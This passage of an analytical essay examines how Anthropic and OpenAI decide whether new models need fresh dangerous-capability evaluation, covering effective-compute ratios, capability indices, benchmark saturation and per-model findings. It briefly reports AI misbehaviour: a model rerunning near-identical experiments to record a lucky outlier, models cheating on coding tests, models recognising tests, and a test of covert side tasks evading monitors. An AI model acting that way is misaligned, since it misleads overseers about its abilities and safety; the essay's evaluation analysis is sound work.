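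The ranges also leave out some sources of error. Dropping benchmarks at random shows how much the result depends on individual tests, but not whether the whole collection is unbalanced. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty and says a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises a related worry, that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks and so inflate its scores relative to Epoch's.

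The same model's published score changes slightly from one system card to the next, because Anthropic recalculates the entire index whenever it adds data. The number of tests also varies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases that model's score of 155.5 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. Anthropic sensibly recalculated the other models' scores on the same 11, which gave 154.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Comparing the 155.5 with an older published score would have mixed a change in the model with a change in the tests.

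Anthropic uses the index mainly to track its pace of progress, because its threshold for automated AI research depends on whether that pace has doubled. It draws one straight line through its best models up to a certain date and another through those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was one point above, which is within the normal error.

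A steeper slope alone is weak evidence of acceleration. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. A slope also doesn't show what caused it. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the jump to specific advances by its human researchers, but conceded that it could not substantiate this publicly. The slope is still of some use in the screening comparison, because if progress really doubles in speed, a fixed six-month interval will cover twice as many points on the index as before.

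### The same model under different conditions

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that presents the tasks, supplies tools and manages what the model can remember. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on such details. The same model might score 60 per cent with a standard harness and 95 per cent with one that manages its memory better.

If a developer tested its reference model with the first harness and its new model with the second, it would mistake a software difference for a large gain in capability. But keeping an old harness for consistency may hide what the new model can do with a better one. Davidson and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which GPT-3.5, inside a program that let it plan, search and reflect, beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt on a coding test. The program used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

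It makes sense to give two models the same harness when measuring the gap between them, but a developer judging risk should give each model the best harness that a realistic attacker could build. These rules conflict when a new harness helps one model more than the other. The developer could test both models both ways, though this would add time and compute to a screen that otherwise needs little of either.

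Small changes to a test can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Anthropic updated its version of a multiple-choice virology test to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful. That seems right, but it means this test could not establish which model was better.

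The measured gap between two models also depends on the scoring rules. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a model's time horizon is 10 hours if testers count attempts in which it cheated as failures, and 240 hours if they count them as successes. Ho and colleagues found a fairly close relation between time horizons and their capability scale. If that relation held for tasks this long, the 24-fold difference would equal roughly a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

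Testers have no obvious way to score an attempt in which the model cheats. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it has not done, while counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Excluding such attempts changes the mix of tasks, because some tasks are easier to cheat on. A developer has to apply the same rule to both models, but even then, if the new model cheats more often, its capability will be harder to estimate than its predecessor's.

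A model can distort a measurement without breaking a rule. Anthropic found that, during internal use, Mythos Preview had optimised a piece of code and then run about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. The code typically ran in about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 as its new best. A benchmark that kept only the fastest run would overstate the model's skill.

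### Tests that no longer separate models

Benchmarks also become worse at separating models as scores approach 100 per cent. On the example benchmark above, which has a difficulty of 2, a fourfold gain in compute takes a model with a capability of 2 from 50 to 61 per cent. It takes a model with a capability of 4 from 98.2 to 98.9 per cent. Capability rises by the same amount in both cases, but on a 200-question test the stronger model gets only one or two more answers right, a difference that mistakes in the answer key can easily hide. The curve is also flat at the bottom, where a benchmark is so hard that weak and middling models all score close to zero.

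Anthropic dropped the cyber benchmark Cybench from the Opus 4.8 system card because it was largely saturated, and dropped CyberGym from the Opus 5 system card for the same reason. It also used automated research tasks to rule out dangerous capability, but Opus 5 passed the top human level on all but two of them. Anthropic no longer relies on these tasks and has stopped listing most of those with a maximum score, since they do not distinguish recent generations of its models.

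Saturation weakens an index as well. Anthropic could place Mythos Preview only roughly on AECI because most of the index's benchmarks were too easy for it. When every available test is near its ceiling, the data can show that a new model is at least as good as the old one, but not how much better it is. The comparison is therefore least certain for the strongest models, where screening matters most because they are closest to a capability threshold.

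Tests without a maximum score prevent models from reaching the top of the scale, but their results are hard to combine. Opus 5 made one computing task run 449 times faster, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5, while Mythos 5 did better on a compiler task and made smaller errors in forecasting. These results don't show how much weight a faster program should get relative to a better compiler score.

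Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but a new benchmark has few results at first, most of them poor, and Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate its difficulty. The developer also has to run the reference model on the new test. Anthropic did this with a task in which a model speeds up the training of a language model. On the original version, Mythos 5 achieved a speedup of 69.6 times and Opus 5 one of 68.5 times, so the two looked equal. Anthropic then made a version that started from already optimised code, on which Mythos 5 achieved a speedup of 8.4 times and Opus 5 one of 14.2 times.

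## What has the test concluded for particular Claude models?

Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest case of a model that Anthropic did not fully assess because it judged the model too similar to an earlier one. Anthropic fully assessed Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but did not explain how much better they were than the models before them. In 2026, the company began comparing each new model with the strongest one whose risks it had already analysed. Several new models were no stronger than that model, and Anthropic therefore tested some of them less thoroughly.

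Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, Sonnet models come next, and Opus was the top class until 2026, when the company added a stronger class called Mythos. Since version 5, it has released each model in this class in two forms. The general public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and approved users get Mythos.

Two of the methods in the table involve people. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much a model helps participants with a task. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

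| Model | Reference model | Anthropic's finding | Testing for weapons risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Opus 4 | Not "notably more capable" | Automated tests only |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | None named | Strong enough to warrant a comprehensive assessment | Automated tests, uplift trial, red-teaming |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | None named | Same as for Opus 4.5 | Automated tests, uplift trials, red-teaming |
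| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Opus 4.6 | "Significantly more capable" | Automated tests, uplift trials, red-teaming |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not more capable overall | Automated tests and three protein-design runs |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Mythos 5.1 | Equal or better on many tests | Included expert red-teaming |
| Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Mainly Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Less capable on most tests | Automated tests only |

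### Claude Opus 4.1

According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither criterion relative to Opus 4, so the policy did not require new evaluations. The six-month criterion is easy to check, because Anthropic had published its assessment of Opus 4 less than three months earlier. The fourfold criterion is not easy to check, because the addendum contains no effective-compute figure for Opus 4.1. Anthropic wrote only that the model's results were "consistent with" a model below the threshold.

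Those results came from tests that Anthropic ran voluntarily. Opus 4.1 already had the ASL-3 safeguards, so staff focused on whether it was near the next level, ASL-4. For weapons, that level meant substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme. For automated research, it meant doing the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Staff ran automated tests of biology, software engineering, AI research and a few cyber skills. They left out uplift trials, expert red-teaming, a second set of AI research tasks and a survey of employees who used the model. They also skipped tests that earlier models had saturated. Anthropic did not ask its government partners to test the model before release.

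| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Long virology task, first version | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Long virology task, second version | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cyber challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Best speedup of a computing task | 72.65x | 58.47x |
| Average speedup of language-model training | 2.99x | 2.84x |
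| Text-based reinforcement learning | 0.625 | 0.425 |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 6.15 | 6.54 |

Opus 4.1 did slightly better in software engineering and cyber, and worse on most of the AI research tasks. It probably had not become worse at AI research, because several of those scores are the best result from a number of attempts and so depend partly on luck. The creative biology scores each had a margin of error of 0.09, nine times the difference between the models.

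Tests this noisy can rule out a very large gain, but they could hardly distinguish a threefold gain from a fivefold one. For example, Opus 4.1 scored about four percentage points higher on the software problems, but nobody outside the company can convert that into effective compute without a baseline curve.

The repeat tests also helped Anthropic correct mistakes in its published results for Opus 4, which it did in the addendum. It had misreported two criteria in a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, and had given the model's rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks, when told not to cheat, as 5 per cent instead of 19 per cent. A developer that relies on an old assessment without rerunning any tests is less likely to notice such errors.

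In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* (2025), a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted most of Anthropic's reasoning. He wrote that some cut-off has to exist, since nobody wants a trivial update to require a full round of tests. Because Anthropic had only just moved to ASL-3, he thought an incremental upgrade was extremely unlikely to cross another important threshold, and he read most of the differences in the scores as noise. But he said the criteria "seem a little loose" when applied to a real model, and he was glad that Anthropic had run tests anyway.

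Mowshowitz's post also contains some evidence that the upgrade was larger than it looked. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, reported a gain of one standard deviation on its junior-developer benchmark, about the same as the gain from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Other testers found no improvement, or found better results with numbers and worse ones in qualitative reasoning. Mowshowitz concluded that Opus 4.1 was probably a better coding agent than its scores indicated, but hardly different at tasks far from coding. If he was right, the average gain across fields could have been well under fourfold while the gain in coding, which matters most for automated AI research, was much closer to fourfold.

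Still, I think Anthropic's decision itself was reasonable, because the model was well below the next level. It scored 0.425 in text-based reinforcement learning, against a threshold of 0.9, and on four of the six computational biology tasks it scored below the level at which Anthropic's partners would have started to worry. Anthropic also published the scores that had fallen along with those that had risen. But outsiders had to take on trust the claim that the gain was less than fourfold.

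### The full assessments of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic justified its next two decisions, on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in nearly identical words. It said both models performed strongly across many evaluations and "thus warranted a comprehensive assessment". Anthropic gave no ratio and named no reference model in either explanation.

That is a strange way to apply the test, which depended on the size of a gain, because a model can perform strongly and still be only slightly better than the last one. The time between releases doesn't explain the difference in treatment either, since Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after less than three months, as Opus 4.1 had followed Opus 4. Either Anthropic estimated that Opus 4.6 was at least four times better, or it chose to do more than its policy required. The vagueness did little harm here because it led to more testing, but it would be harder to excuse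 if Anthropic had skipped the tests.

The assessment of Opus 4.5 also suggests a possible limit of the lighter testing given to Opus 4.1, because the size of the improvement depended on the type of test. Anthropic found Opus 4.5 as good as or slightly better than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on a suite of biology tasks. In an expert uplift trial, however, it was "meaningfully more helpful" than earlier models. Participants scored substantially higher with it and made fewer critical errors, though some errors would still have ruined their protocols.

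Anthropic had left out that kind of trial for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 may not have had a similar hidden gain, but small differences on automated tests were poor evidence that it had none.

Both full assessments left some doubt. Anthropic could easily rule out the automated-research threshold for models below certain benchmark scores, but Opus 4.5 had just reached those scores, so the company also relied on a survey of 18 heavy users of the model. None thought it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher or engineer. Anthropic also admitted that it had ruled out the higher weapons threshold for Opus 4.5 less clearly than it would have liked. For Opus 4.6, it surveyed 16 people about automated research and got the same answer. The doubts carried over to the next comparison, which used Opus 4.6 as its reference.

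### A new reference: the most capable model already analysed

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy. Two months later, it determined that Claude Mythos Preview was "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6, the most capable model in that report. The change of reference model made little difference here, because Opus 4.6 had just been through a comprehensive assessment and could have been the reference under the old rule too.

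Besides the discussion that the finding required, Anthropic wrote a separate assessment of Mythos Preview's misalignment risk, which it judged very low but higher than for previous models. It concluded that the model was below the threshold for automated research, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It limited access to a small number of partners because of the model's cyber skills, though its policy did not require this.

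An informal comparison had already affected how Anthropic handled the model. Early in training, staff saw signs that it would be very strong, so the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use it widely from 24 February. Later in the evaluation, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. A positive finding is fairly robust to such mistakes, since correcting them would only widen the gap, but they could lead to a false finding that a model is no better than its reference.

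The second type of finding soon became common. In May, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance its frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June, it said Sonnet 5 was its most capable Sonnet model but not an advance on its Opus or Mythos models. A model could now improve greatly on the previous version in its line and still need no off-cycle analysis, because Anthropic had already analysed a stronger model.

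### Opus 5 and the three protein-design runs

In July, Anthropic compared Opus 5's overall capability with that of Fable 5, the strongest model then available to the public, and its abilities in weapons-related biology and AI research with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

Anthropic used this finding to judge misalignment risk. It had rated the risk from Fable 5 as very low and saw no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same rating. In August, the company raised its estimate for its models from very low to low. Anthropic (2026) explained in a summary on its Transparency Hub that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 may have been sound, but the Opus 5 rating still needed revising within weeks because it relied on the earlier rating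 of Fable 5.

The comparison in biology was harder. Anthropic ran only automated tests because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, but Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests and occasionally a little better. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model for novel weapons, based mainly on a small set of protein design experiments.

In each experiment, a model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a design campaign by itself. It had to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not to GDF-11, which is almost identical. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs, at different effort settings. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on telling the two targets apart. In the other it delivered nothing and produced no output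 for the last eight hours. Anthropic found that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

Three runs is a small sample, and the fault may be easy to fix. A competent user might tell the model to stop checking and produce the designs, or a slightly later version of Opus 5 might do this without being told. If so, the experiments measured poor elicitation as much as weak capability.

Another test, which asked models to design RNA sequences, gives some support for Anthropic's view. When the models could study eight graded attempts by an earlier model, Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on every measure but one. Without those attempts, Opus 5 scored the same or slightly better. That fits the idea that Opus 5 was worse at long projects in which a researcher learns from earlier results.

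The order of the reasoning is also a bit awkward, because Anthropic reduced the testing on the grounds that Opus 5 was no stronger than Mythos 5, then used results from the reduced testing as evidence for that claim. Expert red-teaming would have been an obvious way to settle the question, but the company skipped it on the same grounds.

The answer affected which biology safeguards Opus 5 received. It got the lighter protections of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 had broad safeguards that also restricted research with both peaceful and harmful uses. By November, Anthropic was using Opus 5 to answer biology requests that the newer Fable 5.2 blocked, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5 has its own filters, but this arrangement makes sense only if it is less dangerous in biology than Fable 5.2.

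In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that evaluations of Opus now take place in the "shadow" of Mythos. He agreed that a model roughly equal to Mythos 5 should get the same result on thresholds that Mythos 5 had not crossed, but said someone should confirm that the model's lower price and higher speed made no difference. At half the price, a user can afford twice as many attempts, which could matter for a long research project even if each attempt is no better.

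The threshold had also changed. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, a model reached the higher weapons threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. By July, a model had to be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy, and he objected that Anthropic had described the change as a clarification. If he is right, a model cleared under the old definition is also clear under the new one, but not necessarily the reverse. Finding that Opus 5 is weaker than a model cleared under the new definition therefore does not settle whether Opus 5 would have been cleared under the old one.

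### The models of autumn 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its most capable model. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and Anthropic found that it matched or exceeded them on many evaluations. It was "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 on AI research, and the two differed only modestly in weapons-related biology.

Opus 5 had also been close to its reference model, but Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 more thoroughly. Anthropic reported that expert red-teamers found the same weaknesses in Opus 5.5 that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher weapons threshold. Opus 5.5 had trouble producing new ideas, and it sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that a non-expert would not notice. Anthropic gave it the broader biology safeguards. On an internal test of engineering problems that Anthropic staff had solved,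 it scored 55.8 per cent, compared with the 85 per cent Anthropic would expect of a model able to replace its researchers. METR's external testing was consistent with the conclusion about AI research.

This evidence would be useful even if the comparison with Mythos 5.1 were wrong. The red-teamers looked for weaknesses that matter in weapons development, and the engineering test had a fixed target that did not depend on any other model.

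For the cheaper models released around the same time, Anthropic relied more on comparison. It found Sonnet 5.5 less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and since Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds, it concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not either. The two models scored almost the same on the company's capability index, at 167.9 and 169.1, yet Anthropic placed Sonnet 5.5 "well below" Opus 5.5 in developing novel weapons. The difference happened to be reassuring in this case, but it was large for two models about one index point apart.

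Anthropic ran only automated tests for weapons risks on Haiku 5.5 because the model was not at the frontier. It put Haiku 5.5's ability to develop new biological weapons below that of Opus 5 and well below that of Sonnet 5.5. These rankings don't quite fit with the company's estimate, on the same page, that Sonnet 5.5 is similar to Opus 5 or below it. If that is right, Haiku 5.5 should be at least as far behind Opus 5 as behind Sonnet 5.5. The discrepancy may be only loose wording, but a developer that relies on such phrases to apply findings from one model to another can't tell exactly how much margin is left.

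Haiku 5.5 is much weaker overall than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it beat both on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It had trouble using those predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic did not think this changed the overall result. The company also did not infer low misalignment risk from low capability alone. It tested whether Haiku 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed when monitors could not see its reasoning. On one test, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 per cent of the time, partly because it often declined to try, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 5.5.

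The latest models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026 on Anthropic's *Announcements* page. Help Net Security reports that METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, and that Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

Whether this model is "significantly" more capable than its predecessors depends on the measure. On a test of finding 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent. Mythos 5.2 therefore found about eight percentage points more and missed 44 per cent fewer. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (Goel, 2026) reports that output is up to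 30 per cent faster and that Fable's price per million input tokens fell from $10 to $8.

Both versions also suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also makes comparing behaviour less informative, because a model that recognises more of its tests may do better on them without being any safer elsewhere.

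### When small gains add up

As the earlier example of threefold gains showed, a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can fail to notice that a model has crossed the fourfold threshold. This can also happen with smaller gains. If each release has 2.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the second release has 6.25 times (2.5 × 2.5) that of the last fully assessed model.

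More generally, if each release improves on the previous one by a factor of *r*, the *n*th release after the last assessed model is at *rⁿ* times that model's level. It reaches the fourfold threshold once *n* is at least ln 4 / ln *r*.

| Gain per release | First release to need an assessment, against the last assessed model | Total gain after six releases, if none had one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | Eighth | 3x |
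| 1.5x | Fourth | 11x |
| 2x | Second | 64x |
| 2.5x | Second | 244x |

The six-month criterion in the 2024 policy was a backstop for developers that wrongly compared each model with its predecessor. If such a developer released a model every two months, each with a 2.5x gain over the last, it would fail to assess the second, at a total gain of 6.25x, but would have to assess the third, at 15.6x, because six months had passed.

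Anthropic compared Opus 4.1 with Opus 4, which had been through a comprehensive assessment, so the comparison did not have this flaw. Opus 4.1 had not been through one, so under that policy it could not become the reference for a later model. Mythos Preview was also compared with a comprehensively assessed model, Opus 4.6.

Later comparisons are less simple because only some findings hold across a chain of models. A finding that a model is no more capable than its reference does hold. If Haiku 5.5 is weaker than Opus 5, and Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, then Haiku 5.5 is weaker than Mythos 5. But a finding that a model is only slightly more capable than its reference may not hold across several comparisons, because the slight gains multiply.

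Anthropic's 2026 findings on AI research include both types. The company judged Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 comparable to or slightly stronger than both, and Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1. Its capability index gives a rough estimate of the total gain. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 when Anthropic recalculated the index in May, and Opus 5.5 scored 169.1 in September. If six to nine points represent a fourfold gain, as the earlier trend suggests, the difference of about 11 points represents a gain of roughly five to twelve times. The scores come from different versions of the index and have wide margins of error, so the true figure could be outside that range.

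In practice, Anthropic had other checks on the accumulation of small capability gains. Expert red-teaming, METR's tests and the August Risk Report all supplied evidence that did not depend on the previous comparison. But the 2026 policy does not require red-teaming or outside testing for each model. If each release in a series fell just short of "significantly more capable", none would require an off-cycle analysis, and only the regular Risk Reports would have to cover them.

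A fixed reference, such as Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's promise of sabotage reports, would avoid the problem. But after a few releases every new frontier model would exceed it, and the comparison would no longer save the developer any work.

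## How do OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide that a new model needs fresh evaluation?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind started with rules based on effective compute and later replaced the numerical thresholds with qualitative criteria. OpenAI now evaluates a deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold that OpenAI's documented safeguards don't yet cover. Google DeepMind considers whether a new version of a model has important new abilities or performs much better than the old one. Both criteria are sensible, but outsiders can rarely check whether a model meets them.

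### OpenAI's twofold rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to running evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

OpenAI's twofold step is smaller than Anthropic's fourfold one, and the rules also treated gains below those levels differently. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a gain of less than fourfold normally meant no further testing until six months had passed. OpenAI gave a doubling as only one example of a change that called for tests, so a smaller gain could call for them too. However, OpenAI did not define "non-trivial", so the doubling was the only firm part of its rule.

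OpenAI's own summary was narrower, promising evaluations of "all our frontier models, including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as Mowshowitz quotes it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A finished model can also become more capable without more training. In an example from the framework, staff discover a much better prompting technique, which would not change a compute ratio. Using the technique, they forecast that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops training that model until it has protections in place.

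OpenAI rated cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy separately because capabilities in different fields may improve at different rates. A rise in any one rating was enough to trigger its commitments.

### The rule since April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer contains the twofold rule, though the changelog doesn't list its removal among the twelve key changes. In the introduction, OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. OpenAI probably dropped the rule for this reason, since it would make compute a worse guide to when a model needs testing.

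The framework now applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a ..." if no existing Safeguards Report addresses its risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on a deployment's protections and how well they work. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

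Suppose OpenAI has rated a model High in cybersecurity and documented its safeguards. A successor with the same safeguards needs a fresh assessment only if it might reach Critical in cybersecurity or a new threshold in another field. So OpenAI compares the new model with a threshold, whereas Anthropic compared a new model with an earlier one. OpenAI's approach prevents a series of small gains from going unnoticed, as long as staff consider the remaining distance to the threshold each time. But they have to estimate that distance before running the tests that would measure it, so they might see no plausible chance that a model with unexpected skill in virology would reach a threshold.

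OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers. In the table, an "agentic system" carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and a "distilled model" is trained to imitate another, usually larger, model.

| Covered deployment | What the framework leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally | What makes a model a "frontier model", beyond the examples of o1 and o3 |
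| An agentic system, even one that only staff use, that represents a "substantial increase in the capability frontier" | How large an increase is substantial, and whether the frontier is OpenAI's or the industry's |
| An existing model under significantly changed conditions, such as when customers can newly fine-tune it or download it | When the change is large enough that the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
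| An incremental update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | What staff must have expected, and how they would notice the surprise |

The example about changed conditions covers cases that a comparison of capabilities alone would miss. For instance, once a model can be downloaded, OpenAI can no longer monitor its users or block their requests.

The wording on incremental updates works less well. Staff can't know that a gain is unexpectedly large until they have measured it, so they have to do some testing before they can decide whether the update needs a fresh evaluation. Read literally, the example also leaves out an update that everyone expected to be much better, though the general rule would still cover it if it might reach a new threshold.

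In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. Quantizing means storing a model's parameters less precisely so that it needs less computing power, and it seems unlikely to add dangerous skills. But even a little fine-tuning can add a lot of capability, as it did for Toolformer.

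OpenAI could have been more precise about a "substantial increase". Elsewhere in the same document, it defines one of its self-improvement thresholds partly by the time needed for a "generational" improvement, and gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example. It could have used that step as a rough yardstick for agentic systems too.

OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on each covered model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can then ask for more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The group also decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear.

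This amounts to a further screen, based mostly on absolute scores. A model ten times better than its predecessor might not go on to expert testing because its scores are still low, while a slightly improved model might need that testing because it has just passed the indicative score. That makes sense, since the danger depends on what a model can do rather than how quickly it improved. But the screen works only if OpenAI has set the indicative scores at the right level.

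The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's six-month criterion, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to address laws in California and the European Union, has a partial one. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

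The exception for an upcoming release is a bit odd, because a better model next month does not make today's model safer, and customers may keep using the older one for a long time.

### Which version is in force?

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The new version had apparently not come out by mid-November. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still took its definition of Critical from the April 2025 text. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses models in the same three fields against the same High and Critical levels.

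The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. Once OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for a model at that level, even a far stronger successor can't reach another cybersecurity threshold, so OpenAI has no further reason under the general rule to test its cyber skills. The framework would still cover a new flagship as a frontier model, but it might not cover an update to an existing one. OpenAI did evaluate GPT-6.2 for Critical cyber capabilities, so the gap has not yet mattered much. OpenAI could close it by adding a higher threshold or a rule about large gains beyond Critical.

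The rewrite may rely less on comparing models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. Under such a rule, starting the next stage of training would trigger the review, however small the expected gain, though someone would still have to decide which runs count as "frontier" runs.

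OpenAI has also proposed returning to a numerical measure, though it does not now apply the proposal as a rule. On 30 November, it called on leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* from РБК-Україна. It suggested combining perplexity, which it described as the nearest thing to an IQ score for a model, with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, much like the loss that developers can use to calculate effective compute, and it too can miss gains from reinforcement learning.

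### "Not a frontier model"

The phrase "frontier model" caused a dispute in April 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April, the day before the date on its new framework, and published no system card. The company said it published none because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Critics objected that GPT-4.1 was a large improvement, which made a safety report more important whatever OpenAI called the model. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it improved on, scored 33.2 per cent. OpenAI later answered that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, a reasoning model released the same week, and that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model.

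Both sides had a point, because they compared GPT-4.1 with different models. It was clearly better at coding than GPT-4o but was not an advance over o3. For judging whether GPT-4.1 had reached a dangerous level, o3 is the more useful reference, provided that OpenAI had assessed o3 properly and that GPT-4.1 was not stronger in some risky field. Anthropic later used the same reasoning when it judged Opus 5 by comparison with Mythos 5, but it published test results for Opus 5 that readers could dispute.

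The missing system card does not show that OpenAI skipped the tests, because the 2023 framework required evaluations but not system cards. A 21-point jump in coding looks like a "non-trivial capability change" under that framework's wording. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises public information about evaluations for "major deployments", another undefined term. A company that decides a release is neither frontier nor major does not have to publish anything about that decision.

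Two months earlier, OpenAI had used the same label for GPT-4.5. The first version of the GPT-4.5 system card said the model was not a frontier model, although it was OpenAI's largest language model, because it added no new frontier capabilities beyond those of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI removed the statement from a later version. It still ran its Preparedness evaluations on GPT-4.5 and reported the results. The next model that OpenAI described as not at the frontier got no published assessment, which suggests that the label did not determine whether a model received one.

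### How OpenAI has handled smaller and updated models since

OpenAI's more recent releases look better in this respect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a short supplement covering an update to GPT-5, described the safety measures as largely the same as before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gave findings for the flagship, Sol, and for two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none reached High in self-improvement.

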